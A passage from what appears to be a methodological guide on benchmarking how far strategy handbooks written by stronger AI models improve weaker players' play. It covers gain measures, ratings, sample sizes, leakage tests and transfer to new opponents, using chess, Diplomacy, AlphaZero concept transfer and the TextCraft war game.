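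| P | 75% | 22% | 25 points | 28 points |
| Q | 72% | 46% | 22 points | 4 points |
| R | 53% | 49% | 3 points | 1 point |

P gains slightly more from good advice than Q does, but it loses even more from bad advice than it gains from good advice, which suggests that it follows advice regardless of quality. Q gains almost as much as P and rejects most of the bad handbook. R loses little from bad advice, but it hardly responds to advice at all, so its small loss is not evidence of good judgement.

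The two numbers also show how reliable an adviser must be before listening to it pays. If advice is good with probability p, the player benefits on average when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, which means when

p > loss / (gain + loss)

The threshold is 53% for P, 15% for Q and 25% for R, though the differences behind R's figure are too small to trust. Miller and colleagues describe a similar threshold. They would consider it worse if a player ignored every oracle less than 40% likely to be friendly than if it ignored only those below 20%. However, their player knows the odds and may become more careful as they get worse. The formula assumes that a player responds to each handbook in the same way whatever the odds.

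A player that wins 10% of its games unaided can lose at most 10 percentage points, so measuring the harm from bad advice fairly requires a weak opponent or an even starting position. The evaluator also has to check that the advice is bad for the player receiving it. In an accidental example from the chess study, gpt-oss-120b's revised keyword descriptions made o3 play worse but raised gpt-oss-120b's own score by 0.085, perhaps because it played so badly unaided that even unreliable suggestions helped. In a card game small enough to solve, the evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by having a program follow the bad handbook exactly and calculating how much it loses.

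## Calculating the gain

In the chess study, o3's descriptions of the engine's move tree helped both gpt-oss-120b and o3 itself. The engine's score, the ceiling, was 0.877. Which player benefited more depends on the measure:

advice gain = advised score − unaided score

share of the gap closed = advice gain / (ceiling score − unaided score)

| | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided score | 0.195 | 0.622 |
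| Advised score | 0.580 | 0.813 |
| Advice gain | 0.385 | 0.191 |
| Gap between unaided score and engine | 0.682 | 0.255 |
| Share of the gap closed | 56% | 75% |

The weaker player gained twice as many points, but the stronger one closed more of its gap. An evaluator should report both the gain and the share of the gap closed. The gain shows how much better the player now plays, but it can't exceed the player's initial gap. o3 could not have gained 0.385, because it started only 0.255 below the engine. The share adjusts for the initial gap but doesn't show how large it was. A player that goes from 86% to 89% under a ceiling of 90% also closes 75% of its gap, though hardly anyone would notice the improvement.

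Neither measure accounts for how hard each part of the gap is to close. A player may be able to close the first half by avoiding simple blunders but have to find hard moves to close the second, so two players that each close half of their gap may not have learned the same amount.

The limits on the gain matter most when an evaluator averages over many tasks. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed results from *SkillsBench*, the test of written instructions for computer tasks. In 921 of 1,531 combinations of agent and task, the agent failed every attempt without instructions, so the instructions could not make it do worse. In another 210 it passed every attempt without them, so they could not raise its score. A low average gain may therefore mean that the advice was poor or that the agent had little room to improve.

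A share for several agents can be calculated in two ways, which can give different results. *SkillsBench* reports a share with 100% as the ceiling and calls it "normalized gain", a measure Hake used in 1998 to compare physics courses. It calculates the share for each agent and then averages the shares. In the chess example, that method gives 66% for the two players together, while averaging their scores first and then calculating one share gives 61%. Either method is defensible, but researchers should say which one they used when they publish a figure.

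### Performance gap recovered

The share resembles "performance gap recovered", a measure Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were studying how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they had the weaker model teach the stronger one. They trained a small model on correct answers, then trained a large model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. To set the ceiling, they trained the large model on correct answers.

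performance gap recovered = (large model's score − small model's score) / (ceiling score − small model's score)

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% after a change to the training method. On chess puzzles, models trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap.

Burns and colleagues' formula looks the same as the one for advice, but zero means something different. A learner at zero is no better than its *teacher*, while an advised player at zero is no better than it was *before the advice*. Training also changed the 2023 learners' weights, while advice only adds text to a player's prompt. A recovered gap of 50% is therefore not comparable to a closed gap of 50%.

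### Choosing the ceiling

Whether the ceiling comes from an engine or from the adviser's own play makes a considerable difference to the chess results:

| Ceiling | Ceiling score | Share closed by gpt-oss-120b | Share closed by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.877 | 56% | 75% |
| o3 playing with the raw tree | 0.851 | 59% | 83% |
| o3 playing unaided | 0.622 | 90% | Undefined, as the gap is zero |

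An engine is the better choice for ranking advisers because it sets the same ceiling for all of them. But some of its skill may be impossible to put into words, in which case no adviser could bring a player to 100%.

Using the adviser's own score as the ceiling measures how much of its ability the adviser passed on. It is a bad basis for ranking advisers because weak advisers get low ceilings. In the invented grid of three advisers and three players, adviser C raised player Y's win rate by 22 points and adviser A raised it by 20, so their advice was about equally useful. But C closed 63% of the gap between Y's unaided win rate and the adviser's own, while A closed only 36%.

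A share above 100% means that the advised player beat the reference. In the chess study, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.654 with o3's revised description, while o3 scored 0.622 unaided, a share of 107%. o3 had the engine's tree when it wrote the description but not when it played unaided, so a fairer reference is o3 playing with the tree, which gives a share of 70%. A share above 100% can also come from luck, or from a player that carries out a plan more reliably than the adviser does. The evaluator should look for the cause and report the figure uncapped, since capping it at 100% would hide the problem.

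The share also depends on how hard the test is. In the part of the chess study that included students, o3, using its own descriptions, closed 100% of its gap when only the main line counted, but 69% when the opponent had three replies. Using the same descriptions, the students closed 56% of their gap on the easier test and 27% on the harder one.

When the gap is small, the share becomes unstable, because any error in the advised score gets divided by the gap:

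error in the share ≈ error in the advised score / gap

If a player scores 70% unaided and 73% with advice, and the ceiling is 74%, it has closed 75% of the gap. If the advised score is wrong by 2 points, the true share closed could be 25% or 125%. With a gap of 40 points, the same error would change the share by only 5 points. In the chess study, run-to-run variation alone gives o3's share a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 7 points, compared with about 3 for gpt-oss-120b.

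If the player beats the ceiling unaided, the denominator is negative and an improvement appears as a negative share. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats Burns and colleagues' measure as invalid in such cases. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found no meaningful pattern in how the measure varied across weak models and relied on plain accuracy instead. A sensible rule for an advice benchmark is to report no share when the gap between the player's unaided score and the ceiling is less than, say, 10 points or its margin of error.

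### Differences in rating

Going from 90% to 95% halves a player's losses, while going from 50% to 55% cuts them by a tenth, but the advice gain is 5 points in both cases. A rating treats them differently. The best-known system is Elo, from chess. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GameBench*, preferred the related Bradley–Terry model for language models. It gives each player a strength and predicts results from the strengths (a and b here):

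probability that A beats B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Elo ratings change after every game because people improve or decline. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that strengths are fixed and fits them to all the games at once, which suits a language model with an unchanging handbook. The evaluator enters the advised and unaided player as two separate competitors and subtracts one rating from the other. Against a single opponent, the difference on the usual chess scale is

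rating gain = 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning with advice / odds of winning unaided)

where the odds are the win rate divided by one minus the win rate. The player in the counters game, which went from 30% to 72%, gained 311 rating points. Going from 50% to 55% is worth 35 points, and going from 90% to 95% is worth 130.

Ratings let evaluators compare players who faced different opponents, but they work badly for players who win or lose nearly every game. A player that loses every game has a rating of minus infinity unless the evaluator adds some imaginary results. Artiles and colleagues added a hundredth of a game for each pair of players in *TextCraft*. Even so, the 95% interval for the rating of Claude Haiku 4.5, which won 4 of 100 games, ran from −969 to −617. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5, which won 51, was less than half as wide. Advice benchmarks usually test weak players, whose unaided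 ratings are the least certain.

A single rating also combines results that may have little in common. In *GameBench*, GPT-4, now long out of date, rated below a player that chose random actions, mostly because it lost every match in one of the nine games. A handbook that works against every opponent except one could likewise get a low rating because of that one opponent.

### Speed of learning

If the adviser rewrites the handbook as it sees more practice games, the evaluator can test several versions and measure how soon the advice becomes useful:

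average gain during learning = average, over all versions tested, of (advised score − unaided score)

Artiles and colleagues tested Haiku with handbooks that their adviser wrote after 12, 24, 36 and 48 practice games. Against Sonnet with thinking off, Haiku won 14, 18, 20 and 19 of 20 games. Against Sonnet with a high thinking setting, it won 5, 4, 7 and 11 with the same handbooks. Learning looks fast in the first case and slow in the second, so a learning speed means little without a description of the opponent.

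The average also doesn't show how well the player does with the last handbook. A player that wins 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its games with four successive handbooks has the same average as one that wins 50% with each, but most people would prefer the last handbook from the first series. The measure mostly shows how quickly the adviser learns what this player needs, because the player remembers nothing between games and only the handbook changes.

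### How many games are enough

The 11 wins in 20 games look like a win rate of 55%. But when Artiles and colleagues tested the same handbook again, with the same two models and settings, Haiku won only 3 of 10. Both results are compatible with a true win rate of about 50%. The standard error of a win rate p over n games is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 11 wins in 20, this is 11 percentage points. A 95% interval, which is about two standard errors either side, runs from roughly 34% to 74% by Wilson's method, a version that works better with few games. The unaided score has an error too, and the two combine:

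standard error of the gain = √(advised standard error² + unaided standard error²)

Before the test, the evaluator can estimate how many games each condition needs to detect a rise from p₀ to p₁:

games per condition ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The number 7.85 comes from two common conventions, a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of games needed. Detecting a rise in win rate from 50% to 60% takes 385 games per condition, while a rise to 70% takes about 90 and a rise to 55% takes about 1,560.

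Many tests are far too small by this standard. *SkillsBench* gave each agent three attempts per task and condition. Zhang and Long estimate that, even with results from 18 agents combined, the test could reliably detect harm from instructions only if they lowered the pass rate on a task by at least about 24 percentage points. With ten attempts, it could detect a drop of about 13 points.

Choosing cases by their results creates a further error, known as regression to the mean. Zhang and Long picked the combinations in which agents had passed at least 80% of their attempts without instructions. When they used those same attempts to measure the effect of the instructions, the instructions seemed to lower the pass rate by 20.8 points. When they used attempts they had set aside, the difference was 0.1 points. Many of the agents had been lucky the first time. Similarly, if an evaluator tries ten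 handbooks and publishes the best one's score, part of that score is luck, so the chosen handbook should be tested again on new games.

### Same deals, swapped sides

The formula for the number of games assumes that results in the two conditions are independent. An evaluator who uses the same deals in both conditions needs fewer games than the formula gives. To repeat the deals, the evaluator uses each seed, the number from which a program generates its random events, once in each condition.

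Suppose a player plays the same 200 deals with and without advice. It wins 70 both times, loses 80 both times, wins 35 only with advice and wins 15 only without it. Its win rate rises from 42.5% to 52.5%. If the games are treated as unrelated, the 95% interval for the gain is about 0 to 20 points. A paired calculation, which uses the difference on each deal, narrows the interval to about 3 to 17 points. Without pairing, the same precision would take about twice as many games. Pairing helps less in games where the seed has little influence on who wins.

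If the player also plays each deal from both sides, the two games count as one observation, since they share the same luck. In *TextCraft*, models won almost equally often from the two starting positions overall (444 games and 451), but Qwen3.8-27B won 28% from one and 48% from the other. With 18 models, that gap may be chance, and playing both sides keeps it from biasing the result either way.

### Several handbooks as well as many games

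Because one adviser's handbooks can vary in quality, the uncertainty about the adviser has two parts:

variance of the adviser's average score ≈ variance between handbooks / number of handbooks + variance between games / total number of games

Suppose that an adviser's handbooks differ in quality with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the evaluator can run 200 games. With one handbook, the standard error is 10.6 points, and extra games could not bring it below 10. Five handbooks with 40 games each reduce it to 5.7 points, and twenty with 10 games each reduce it to 4.2. Writing a handbook usually costs little compared with playing the games, so it is normally better to spend the money on more handbooks.

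It is unclear how much handbooks vary in quality. Artiles and colleagues tested seven handbooks that their advisers had written from practice games, each on the same ten combinations of seed and side. The weaker system won between 3 and 7 of its ten games with each handbook. Chance alone could easily produce that spread (p = 0.72), but ten games per handbook may also be too few to reveal substantial differences in quality.

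### Replaying critical positions

Full games are expensive, and advice may make no difference on most turns. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) developed a cheaper method, Critical State Analysis, for Diplomacy with free negotiation between the players. They save the game at an important moment and replay only that phase 30 to 120 times under each condition. This uses about one eightieth of the tokens that the same number of full games would, and 120 replays can cost less than $10. In their main benchmark, by comparison, each model plays 20 full games as France, which costs $15 to $250 per model.

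In one experiment, all the other powers saw Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over by an assigned method. The model tried each method 20 times in this same situation, which full games would rarely have repeated. Lying and sincere apology worked noticeably better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness.

For an advice benchmark, the evaluator could save 50 positions, have the player choose a move in each 20 times with the handbook and 20 times without it, and have an engine rate the moves. The number of positions matters more than the number of repeats, for the same reason that the number of handbooks matters more than the number of games. The evaluator should choose the positions before seeing the handbook, to avoid favoring those the handbook covers best.

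Replays are good for developing and comparing advice, but they can miss the effect of a plan that takes many turns to work, so the main result should come from full games. Duffy and colleagues used both replays and full games. They rewrote their prompts to push models to attack, with lines such as "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn", which is strategic advice written by people. In full games, the strongest version of the prompts raised a small model's wins as France from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so ten games per condition are enough to detect it.

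### What the advice costs

The simplest measure of efficiency is the gain per token of advice:

gain per token = advice gain / number of tokens in the advice

Dividing the gain by the number of words favours very short advice. Suppose that handbooks of 50, 200 and 800 words bring gains of 12, 18 and 20 points. The gains per 100 words are then 24, 9 and 2.5 points, so the shortest handbook scores highest although it helps least. Measuring what each extension adds is more useful. The first 150 extra words add 6 points, and the next 600 add only 2.

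Longer advice can help less than shorter advice. *SoK* (2026), a review of written skills for AI agents, reports from an earlier version of *SkillsBench* that skills with two or three modules raised pass rates by 18.6 points, while those with four or more raised them by 5.9. The longer skills may have been used on harder tasks, so length is not necessarily the cause.

The player also pays to read the advice every time it moves. A *TextCraft* handbook can have up to 8,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, and the average tournament game lasted 112 turns. That adds over 200,000 tokens to a game. The full cost is

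cost per advised game = player's usual cost + cost of reading the advice + cost of producing the advice / number of games that use it

The advice was fairly cheap to produce. Artiles and colleagues paid $378 for 136 sessions with the adviser, or about $2.80 each. Twelve sessions at that price plus Haiku's 48 practice games cost roughly $55, about as much as 18 games played by Sonnet.

Anyone who only wants to win should compare the advised player with the best unaided player that the same money would buy:

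value at equal cost = advised score − score of the best unaided player at the same cost per game

By this measure, the handbook was a poor investment. Haiku cost $0.46 per game in the tournament, where it had no handbook, and won 11 of 20 games against Sonnet when given one. GLM 5.3 Flash cost $0.23 per game and, without any advice, scored 4.5 out of 10 against Sonnet. The two tests used different maps and few games, but a buyer could evidently have had similar play for half the price by switching from Haiku to GLM.

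This is weak evidence about the quality of the advice. When the weak model stands in for a person, a cheaper and stronger model cannot replace it, because the evaluator wants to know how much advice helps someone who still makes the decisions.

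## Testing whether the player understood or copied

A player that wins far more games after reading a handbook may have understood the strategy, or it may have copied its moves from the text. The advice gain is the same in both cases. The difference appears only when the game departs from what the handbook describes, so an evaluator has to create such departures.

### Three levels

The counters game shows three levels of what a player might be able to do with advice. The lowest is *copying*, where the player makes a move that the adviser named. For example, the adviser says to take one counter on the first turn, and the player takes one. The next is *applying*, where the player uses a stated rule in positions the adviser never mentioned. If the rule is to make four with whatever the opponent takes, the player takes one after the opponent takes three. The highest is *adapting*, where the player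 changes the plan when the rule stops working. Suppose each side may now take up to four counters. Making four no longer wins, and it is impossible after the opponent takes four. The player now has to make five, because the opponent must still always face a multiple of one more than the largest allowed move.

The adviser's two sentences in the original example left out that reason. A player that adapts anyway has worked out the reason alone, and might have done so without any advice. A fair test of whether a player can adapt therefore needs a handbook that gives reasons, and it also needs the unaided player's score in the changed game.

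These levels describe behaviour and do not settle what understanding is. A player could in principle reach the highest level by using an enormous table of responses, and a person who understands a plan may still carry it out badly. The evaluator only needs to know how far the advice still helps beyond the examples it gives. Asking the player to explain the strategy is a poor substitute for watching it play. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) describes a language model that stated the rules of a game but skipped the step of testing them.

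Six tests, ordered from most lenient to strictest, can place a player on this scale. The numbers in the table are invented. Both players win 30% of their games unaided and 60% with the handbook. Their unaided win rate stays at 30% in every altered condition.

| Test | Copier | Understander | Highest level it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the adviser | 90% of moves | 85% of moves | Copying |
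| Named moves removed from the advice | 31% | 52% | Applying |
| Adviser withdrawn | 30% | 47% | Applying |
| New positions that need the same idea | 32% | 50% | Applying |
| New opponent | 34% | 46% | Adapting |
| Changed rule | 18% | 45% | Adapting |

### Agreement, and advice without moves

The evaluator measures agreement by having the adviser choose a move in each test position and counting how often the player chooses the same one. A player that copies the advice and one that understands it will both score high, so the evaluator can't distinguish them by high agreement alone. Low agreement combined with a large gain suggests that the player uses the advice in some way other than copying.

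Agreement can also be high for reasons unrelated to the advice. In the Diplomacy study, the novices' plans already matched most of the suggestions at the start of a turn. The evaluator should therefore also test a copy of the player that has not read the handbook, and subtract its agreement from the player's.

Removing the named moves from the advice is a stricter test. In a card game, "raise with a pair of jacks" might become "raise when a bonus lifts your total above what the opponent probably holds". A player that was only copying then scores about the same as it did with no advice, while one that understood the advice scores only slightly lower than it did with the named moves.

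This test can mislead in both directions. Deleting the moves may also delete information that a player needs even if it understands the advice, so a large drop in performance could mean that the edited advice was too vague for anyone. A small drop can mislead too, because a move can survive the editing. "Capture the undefended piece" names no square, but it still identifies the move if only one piece is undefended. Advisers may also put moves back in, as o3 did when Cui and colleagues asked it to describe a puzzle's general concepts.

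### Measuring leakage

Researchers who study explanations of AI models have faced the same problem. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues had one model answer questions and explain its answers. A second model, the simulator, then predicted those answers. An explanation is useful if it helps the simulator predict correctly, but the simulator may also succeed because the question was easy or because the explanation restates the answer.

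To allow for easy questions, they subtracted the simulator's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. To detect leakage, they hid the question and showed the simulator only the explanation. If it could still name the answer, they counted the explanation as leaking. They calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and took the plain average of the two:

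leakage-adjusted score = (gain where the explanation leaks + gain where it does not) / 2

The same calculation works for advice about individual positions in a game. Suppose an adviser comments on 200 positions. In 120 of them, the comment reveals the right move, and the player finds it 30 percentage points more often than without advice. In the other 80, the gain is 5 points.

raw gain = (120 × 30 + 80 × 5) / 200 = 20 points

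adjusted gain = (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5 points

A handbook needs a different check for leakage, because nobody can guess the move from general advice without seeing the position. The evaluator could count a move as leaked if the handbook names it for that exact situation.

Hase and colleagues weight the two groups equally so that the larger one does not dominate. The score therefore doesn't depend on how often an adviser leaks, which can produce odd results. An adviser that leaked in only 40 positions, with the same gains of 30 where it leaked and 5 where it didn't, would also score 17.5, even though its raw gain would be only 10. An adviser whose comments helped only when they gave away the move, with gains of 30 and 0, would still score 15.

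The score also becomes unreliable when one group is small. If 190 of the 200 comments leaked, the remaining ten would determine half the result. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that the score is undefined when every explanation leaks and can be high when all but one do.

For an advice benchmark, it seems better to publish both gains and the size of each group. In the example, the 5 points are the evidence that the player can apply advice, and the raw 20 points are what someone using the adviser would get. Even the 5 points should be interpreted with care, because the adviser chose where to name a move and the two groups of positions may differ in difficulty. With one of Hase and colleagues' methods, explanations tended to leak the answer when it was already easy to predict.

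Their results show that leakage can hide a large difference between explanations. On a set of common-sense questions, simulators predicted 92.3% of the answers with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people, but the leakage-adjusted scores were −1.3 and 14.7 points, respectively.

The automatic check for leakage was less dependable. Three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 examples. The automatic check had passed 214 explanations as non-leaking, but the researchers could name the answer from the explanation alone for 87 of them. The simulator was a small model that is now obsolete, and a stronger one would presumably miss fewer hints. Crowdworkers' ratings were no substitute, because the best predictor of a high rating was that the explanation gave away the answer.

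Newer language models add a further difficulty because they can often give the right answer without help. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulators predicted another model's text classifications. Half of those classifications were wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Simulators given only the task description and category names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

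Replacing the category names with neutral labels, such as "Class_1", stopped the simulators from relying on prior knowledge. But a dummy explanation that only revealed the name behind each label then beat every real method, though it contained nothing about how the model made its decisions. Disguising the names in the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because a synonym can reveal as much. Poché and colleagues recommend always including such a dummy for comparison. In an advice benchmark, a bare list of the adviser's moves can serve as the dummy.

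### Withdrawing the adviser

If the adviser stops giving advice before the test, the player has nothing to copy. Pruthi and colleagues based their design on this idea. A student model learns to predict a teacher model's answers from examples, with or without the teacher's explanations. No student sees an explanation during the test.

value of the explanations = test accuracy after training with them − test accuracy after training without them

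They compare the student to someone who studies a university's past admission decisions to predict the next ones. The university's reasons would help if they revealed its criteria, but a stock sentence about the large number of applications would not.

To check that leaking the teacher's answer no longer helped, they invented explanations that only encoded that answer. The explanation highlighted the first tenth of the words in film reviews that the teacher judged positive, and the next tenth in negative ones. This code could earn a perfect score in a test that showed explanations alongside the questions. In their test, it either didn't help or lowered accuracy. One student trained on 1,000 reviews reached 91.5% accuracy without explanations, 82.8% with the code and 93.9% with the best genuine explanation method.

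The benefit of explanations depends on how many examples the student sees. Explanations written by people raised accuracy by 6.0 points when the student trained on 600 reviews, but by only 2.9 points when it trained on 1,200. With enough examples, a student can work out the pattern without help. An advice benchmark should therefore vary the number of worked examples the player receives and report each number.

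Pruthi and colleagues also tried the design on 30 crowdworkers, who saw 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the model's output on 20 reviews without them. Accuracy was 68% and 69% with two genuine explanation methods and 75% with random highlighting. The differences could easily be chance, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out a benefit for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still restricts explanations during the test, allowing only those that highlight parts of the input, since free text could give away the answer.

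Language-model players need a different setup, because deleting the handbook from the prompt restores the unaided player. The evaluator can leave explained examples in the prompt and give no advice on the test positions. Saha and colleagues did this with questions and found a small benefit on the unexplained questions. Alternatively, the player can write its own notes after reading the handbook and then play from the notes alone. The notes need a strict length limit, or a player that only copies will reproduce the handbook. In either version, such a player should fall back to its unaided score, unless the test positions are similar enough to the examples for it to copy from them.

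### New positions, and four grandmasters

The next test keeps the advice but uses positions that look different yet need the same idea. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied this principle to questions by having GPT-5-mini predict another model's answer to an altered question, sometimes with that model's explanation of its answer to the original question. Rewriting the explanations in more fluent prose did not necessarily make them more useful.

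In the most ambitious test of this kind, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that had taught itself chess, and passed them on to four human grandmasters through example positions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. To find concepts, they used difficult positions, in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. For many of the concepts, v had to satisfy

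v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity on the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In other words, the concept had to be at least as present in the plan that AlphaZero chose. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality. They also kept as many entries of v as possible at zero, to strip out irrelevant detail.

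This produced far too many candidate concepts, including some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only those that a weaker network could learn. This network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished system in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others.

As a control, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. Without that control, any improvement from a stronger player's lessons might have been mistaken for learning the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A novelty check removed 27.1% of the remainder, keeping concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

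The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, went through three phases. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them, and puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase.

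| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to e3. The weakness made a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

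Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a grandmaster who found the right move in one puzzle on this concept before being taught it, but missed the right move in another afterwards.

The results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight increases, three ties and two decreases with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than the published standard error suggests.

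The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is also unclear. They had no control using random positions, as the student network did. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to that. The later puzzles may also have been easier. However, the scoring may have understated the improvement because it accepted only AlphaZero's move. In their comments on the later puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned that move and then chose a different one, which counted as a failure. With four people, these effects could easily distort the totals, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

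Language-model players could go through the same three phases, with hundreds of puzzles and a second group that studies random positions. A player that only copied would do no better on the new puzzles than it did before the teaching. The evaluator has to make sure that the puzzles are new to the players, and rewording a familiar game is not enough. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) gave models tic-tac-toe with reworded rules. They played about as well as before, and their written reasoning shows that they often recognised the game.

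### Changing the opponent or a rule

Advice can pass all these tests and still depend on the habits of one opponent. Cui and colleagues' puzzle procedure guards against this on a small scale by trying replies off the main line, and Artiles and colleagues tested their *TextCraft* players on maps and opponents that were not in the practice games. A player that understood the advice keeps more of its gain after such a change than a copier, whose gain shrinks or disappears because it keeps following the old plan. The new opponent may also be weaker than the old one, which would make a copier look adaptable, so the unaided player must also face it.

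Switching opponents in the middle of a game shows whether the player notices the change. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) replaced one fixed strategy with another partway through the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The language models recognised the switch and changed their play, but more slowly than people did. A benchmark could count the turns between the switch and the player's change of plan. It would also need games without a switch, because a player that constantly changes its plan would appear to react quickly.

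The strictest test changes a rule so that the recommended move becomes wrong while the reasoning behind it still holds. In the card game where each king loses three points, a handbook might advise treating a king like a ten, because the penalty cancels its higher rank. The evaluator then moves the penalty from kings to queens, so a king is now worth 13 points and a queen 9.

A player that copies the handbook keeps undervaluing kings and may do worse than it would with no advice. A player that distrusts the handbook and ignores it matches its unaided score. Only a player that has adopted the reasoning, subtracting the penalty before valuing a card, should beat its unaided score. But if the handbook is wrong throughout, no response is better than ignoring it.

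A player may also fail because it overlooked the new rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) checked for this when it tested language models on 11 tasks with altered rules. One task asked the models whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, and a separate question asked where those pieces now stood. GPT-4 and the other models of the time did consistently worse under altered rules, though mostly better than chance. In the card game, the equivalent check is to ask the player what a king and a queen are worth.

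Rules that change during play are harder still. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) tested models on a puzzle game in which players rewrite the rules by pushing blocks of text. Smaller models struggled to apply the changes, and GPT-4o did better but still had difficulty. These models are old too, but it is simpler to change the rule before the game starts, unless the evaluator wants to measure how quickly the player notices the change.

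A rule change must appear in both the rulebook and the game program, or a player that reads the rulebook carefully will lose for doing so. *GENSTRAT* runs 19 kinds of consistency check between the two and has a model from a different family rebuild each game from its rulebook alone. Comparing the rebuilt games with the originals turned up 82 possible discrepancies across the 50 games, and *GENSTRAT* settled each one by replaying it.

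### When good advice names a move

A chess coach who sees a student about to miss a forced win should say which move wins. A benchmark that penalised every named move would reward vague advice. Hase and colleagues do not consider an explanation bad just because it leaks the answer. They estimate that human explanations did so about 85% of the time for common-sense questions and about 97% for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Artiles and colleagues suspect that weak models in particular do better with a specific plan than with broad advice they have to judge for themselves.

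This is a good reason not to base the main score on advice with the moves removed. Instead, the evaluator can let the adviser name any number of moves in the practice games and score the player only on held-out positions. A named move then serves as an example, as in most chess books, and raises the score only if the player can use the idea in another position. The evaluator can still remove the moves afterwards to find out where a gain came from.

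How much copying matters also depends on what the advice is for. Someone with a single decision to make loses nothing by copying a good answer, but someone who must later act without the adviser, or notice that its advice is out of date, needs to be able to apply or adapt the advice. A handbook full of concrete moves could produce the largest gain in familiar positions and the smallest in new ones, so the evaluator should report the two gains separately.

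## A test of transfer to new opponents: TextCraft

In the chess study, the engine that supplied the strategy also chose the opponent's replies, so the study did not test the advice against an unfamiliar opponent. Artiles and colleagues tested whether advice helps against new opponents. Two weak models practised a strategy game against simple programs, a stronger model turned the records of those games into handbooks, and the weak models then used the handbooks when playing against other language models.

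### The game and the models

*TextCraft* is a war game on a 32-by-32 grid. Each side starts with a command centre, two workers and a small stock of resources, and wins by destroying the opponent's command centre. Workers mine more resources, which each side uses to produce more workers, buildings and fighters. Both sides give their orders simultaneously every turn, and each sees only what is near its own units. The model controls everything, from the economy to which enemy each fighter shoots at.

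Each of the three basic fighters counters one of the others. Marauders do 40% extra damage to soldiers, soldiers do 30% extra to strikers, and strikers do 20% extra to marauders. But marauders can shoot from four squares away, while strikers have to stand next to their target, so building marauders early is a good plan against many opponents even though strikers counter them.

To establish how strong each model was, Artiles and colleagues ran a tournament of 18 models. They first had each model play against itself to find its best thinking setting and whether it benefited from keeping notes. Each model then met ten opponents and played each of them ten times, on five maps from both sides. Six of the models matter for the advice experiment:

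| Model | Rank | Wins in 100 games | Role in the advice experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 | Adviser in three repeat runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 76 | Opponent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 49 | Main adviser, and opponent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 51 | Opponent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 41 | Player |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 4 | Player |

Sol ranks above Sonnet despite winning fewer games because it faced stronger opponents.

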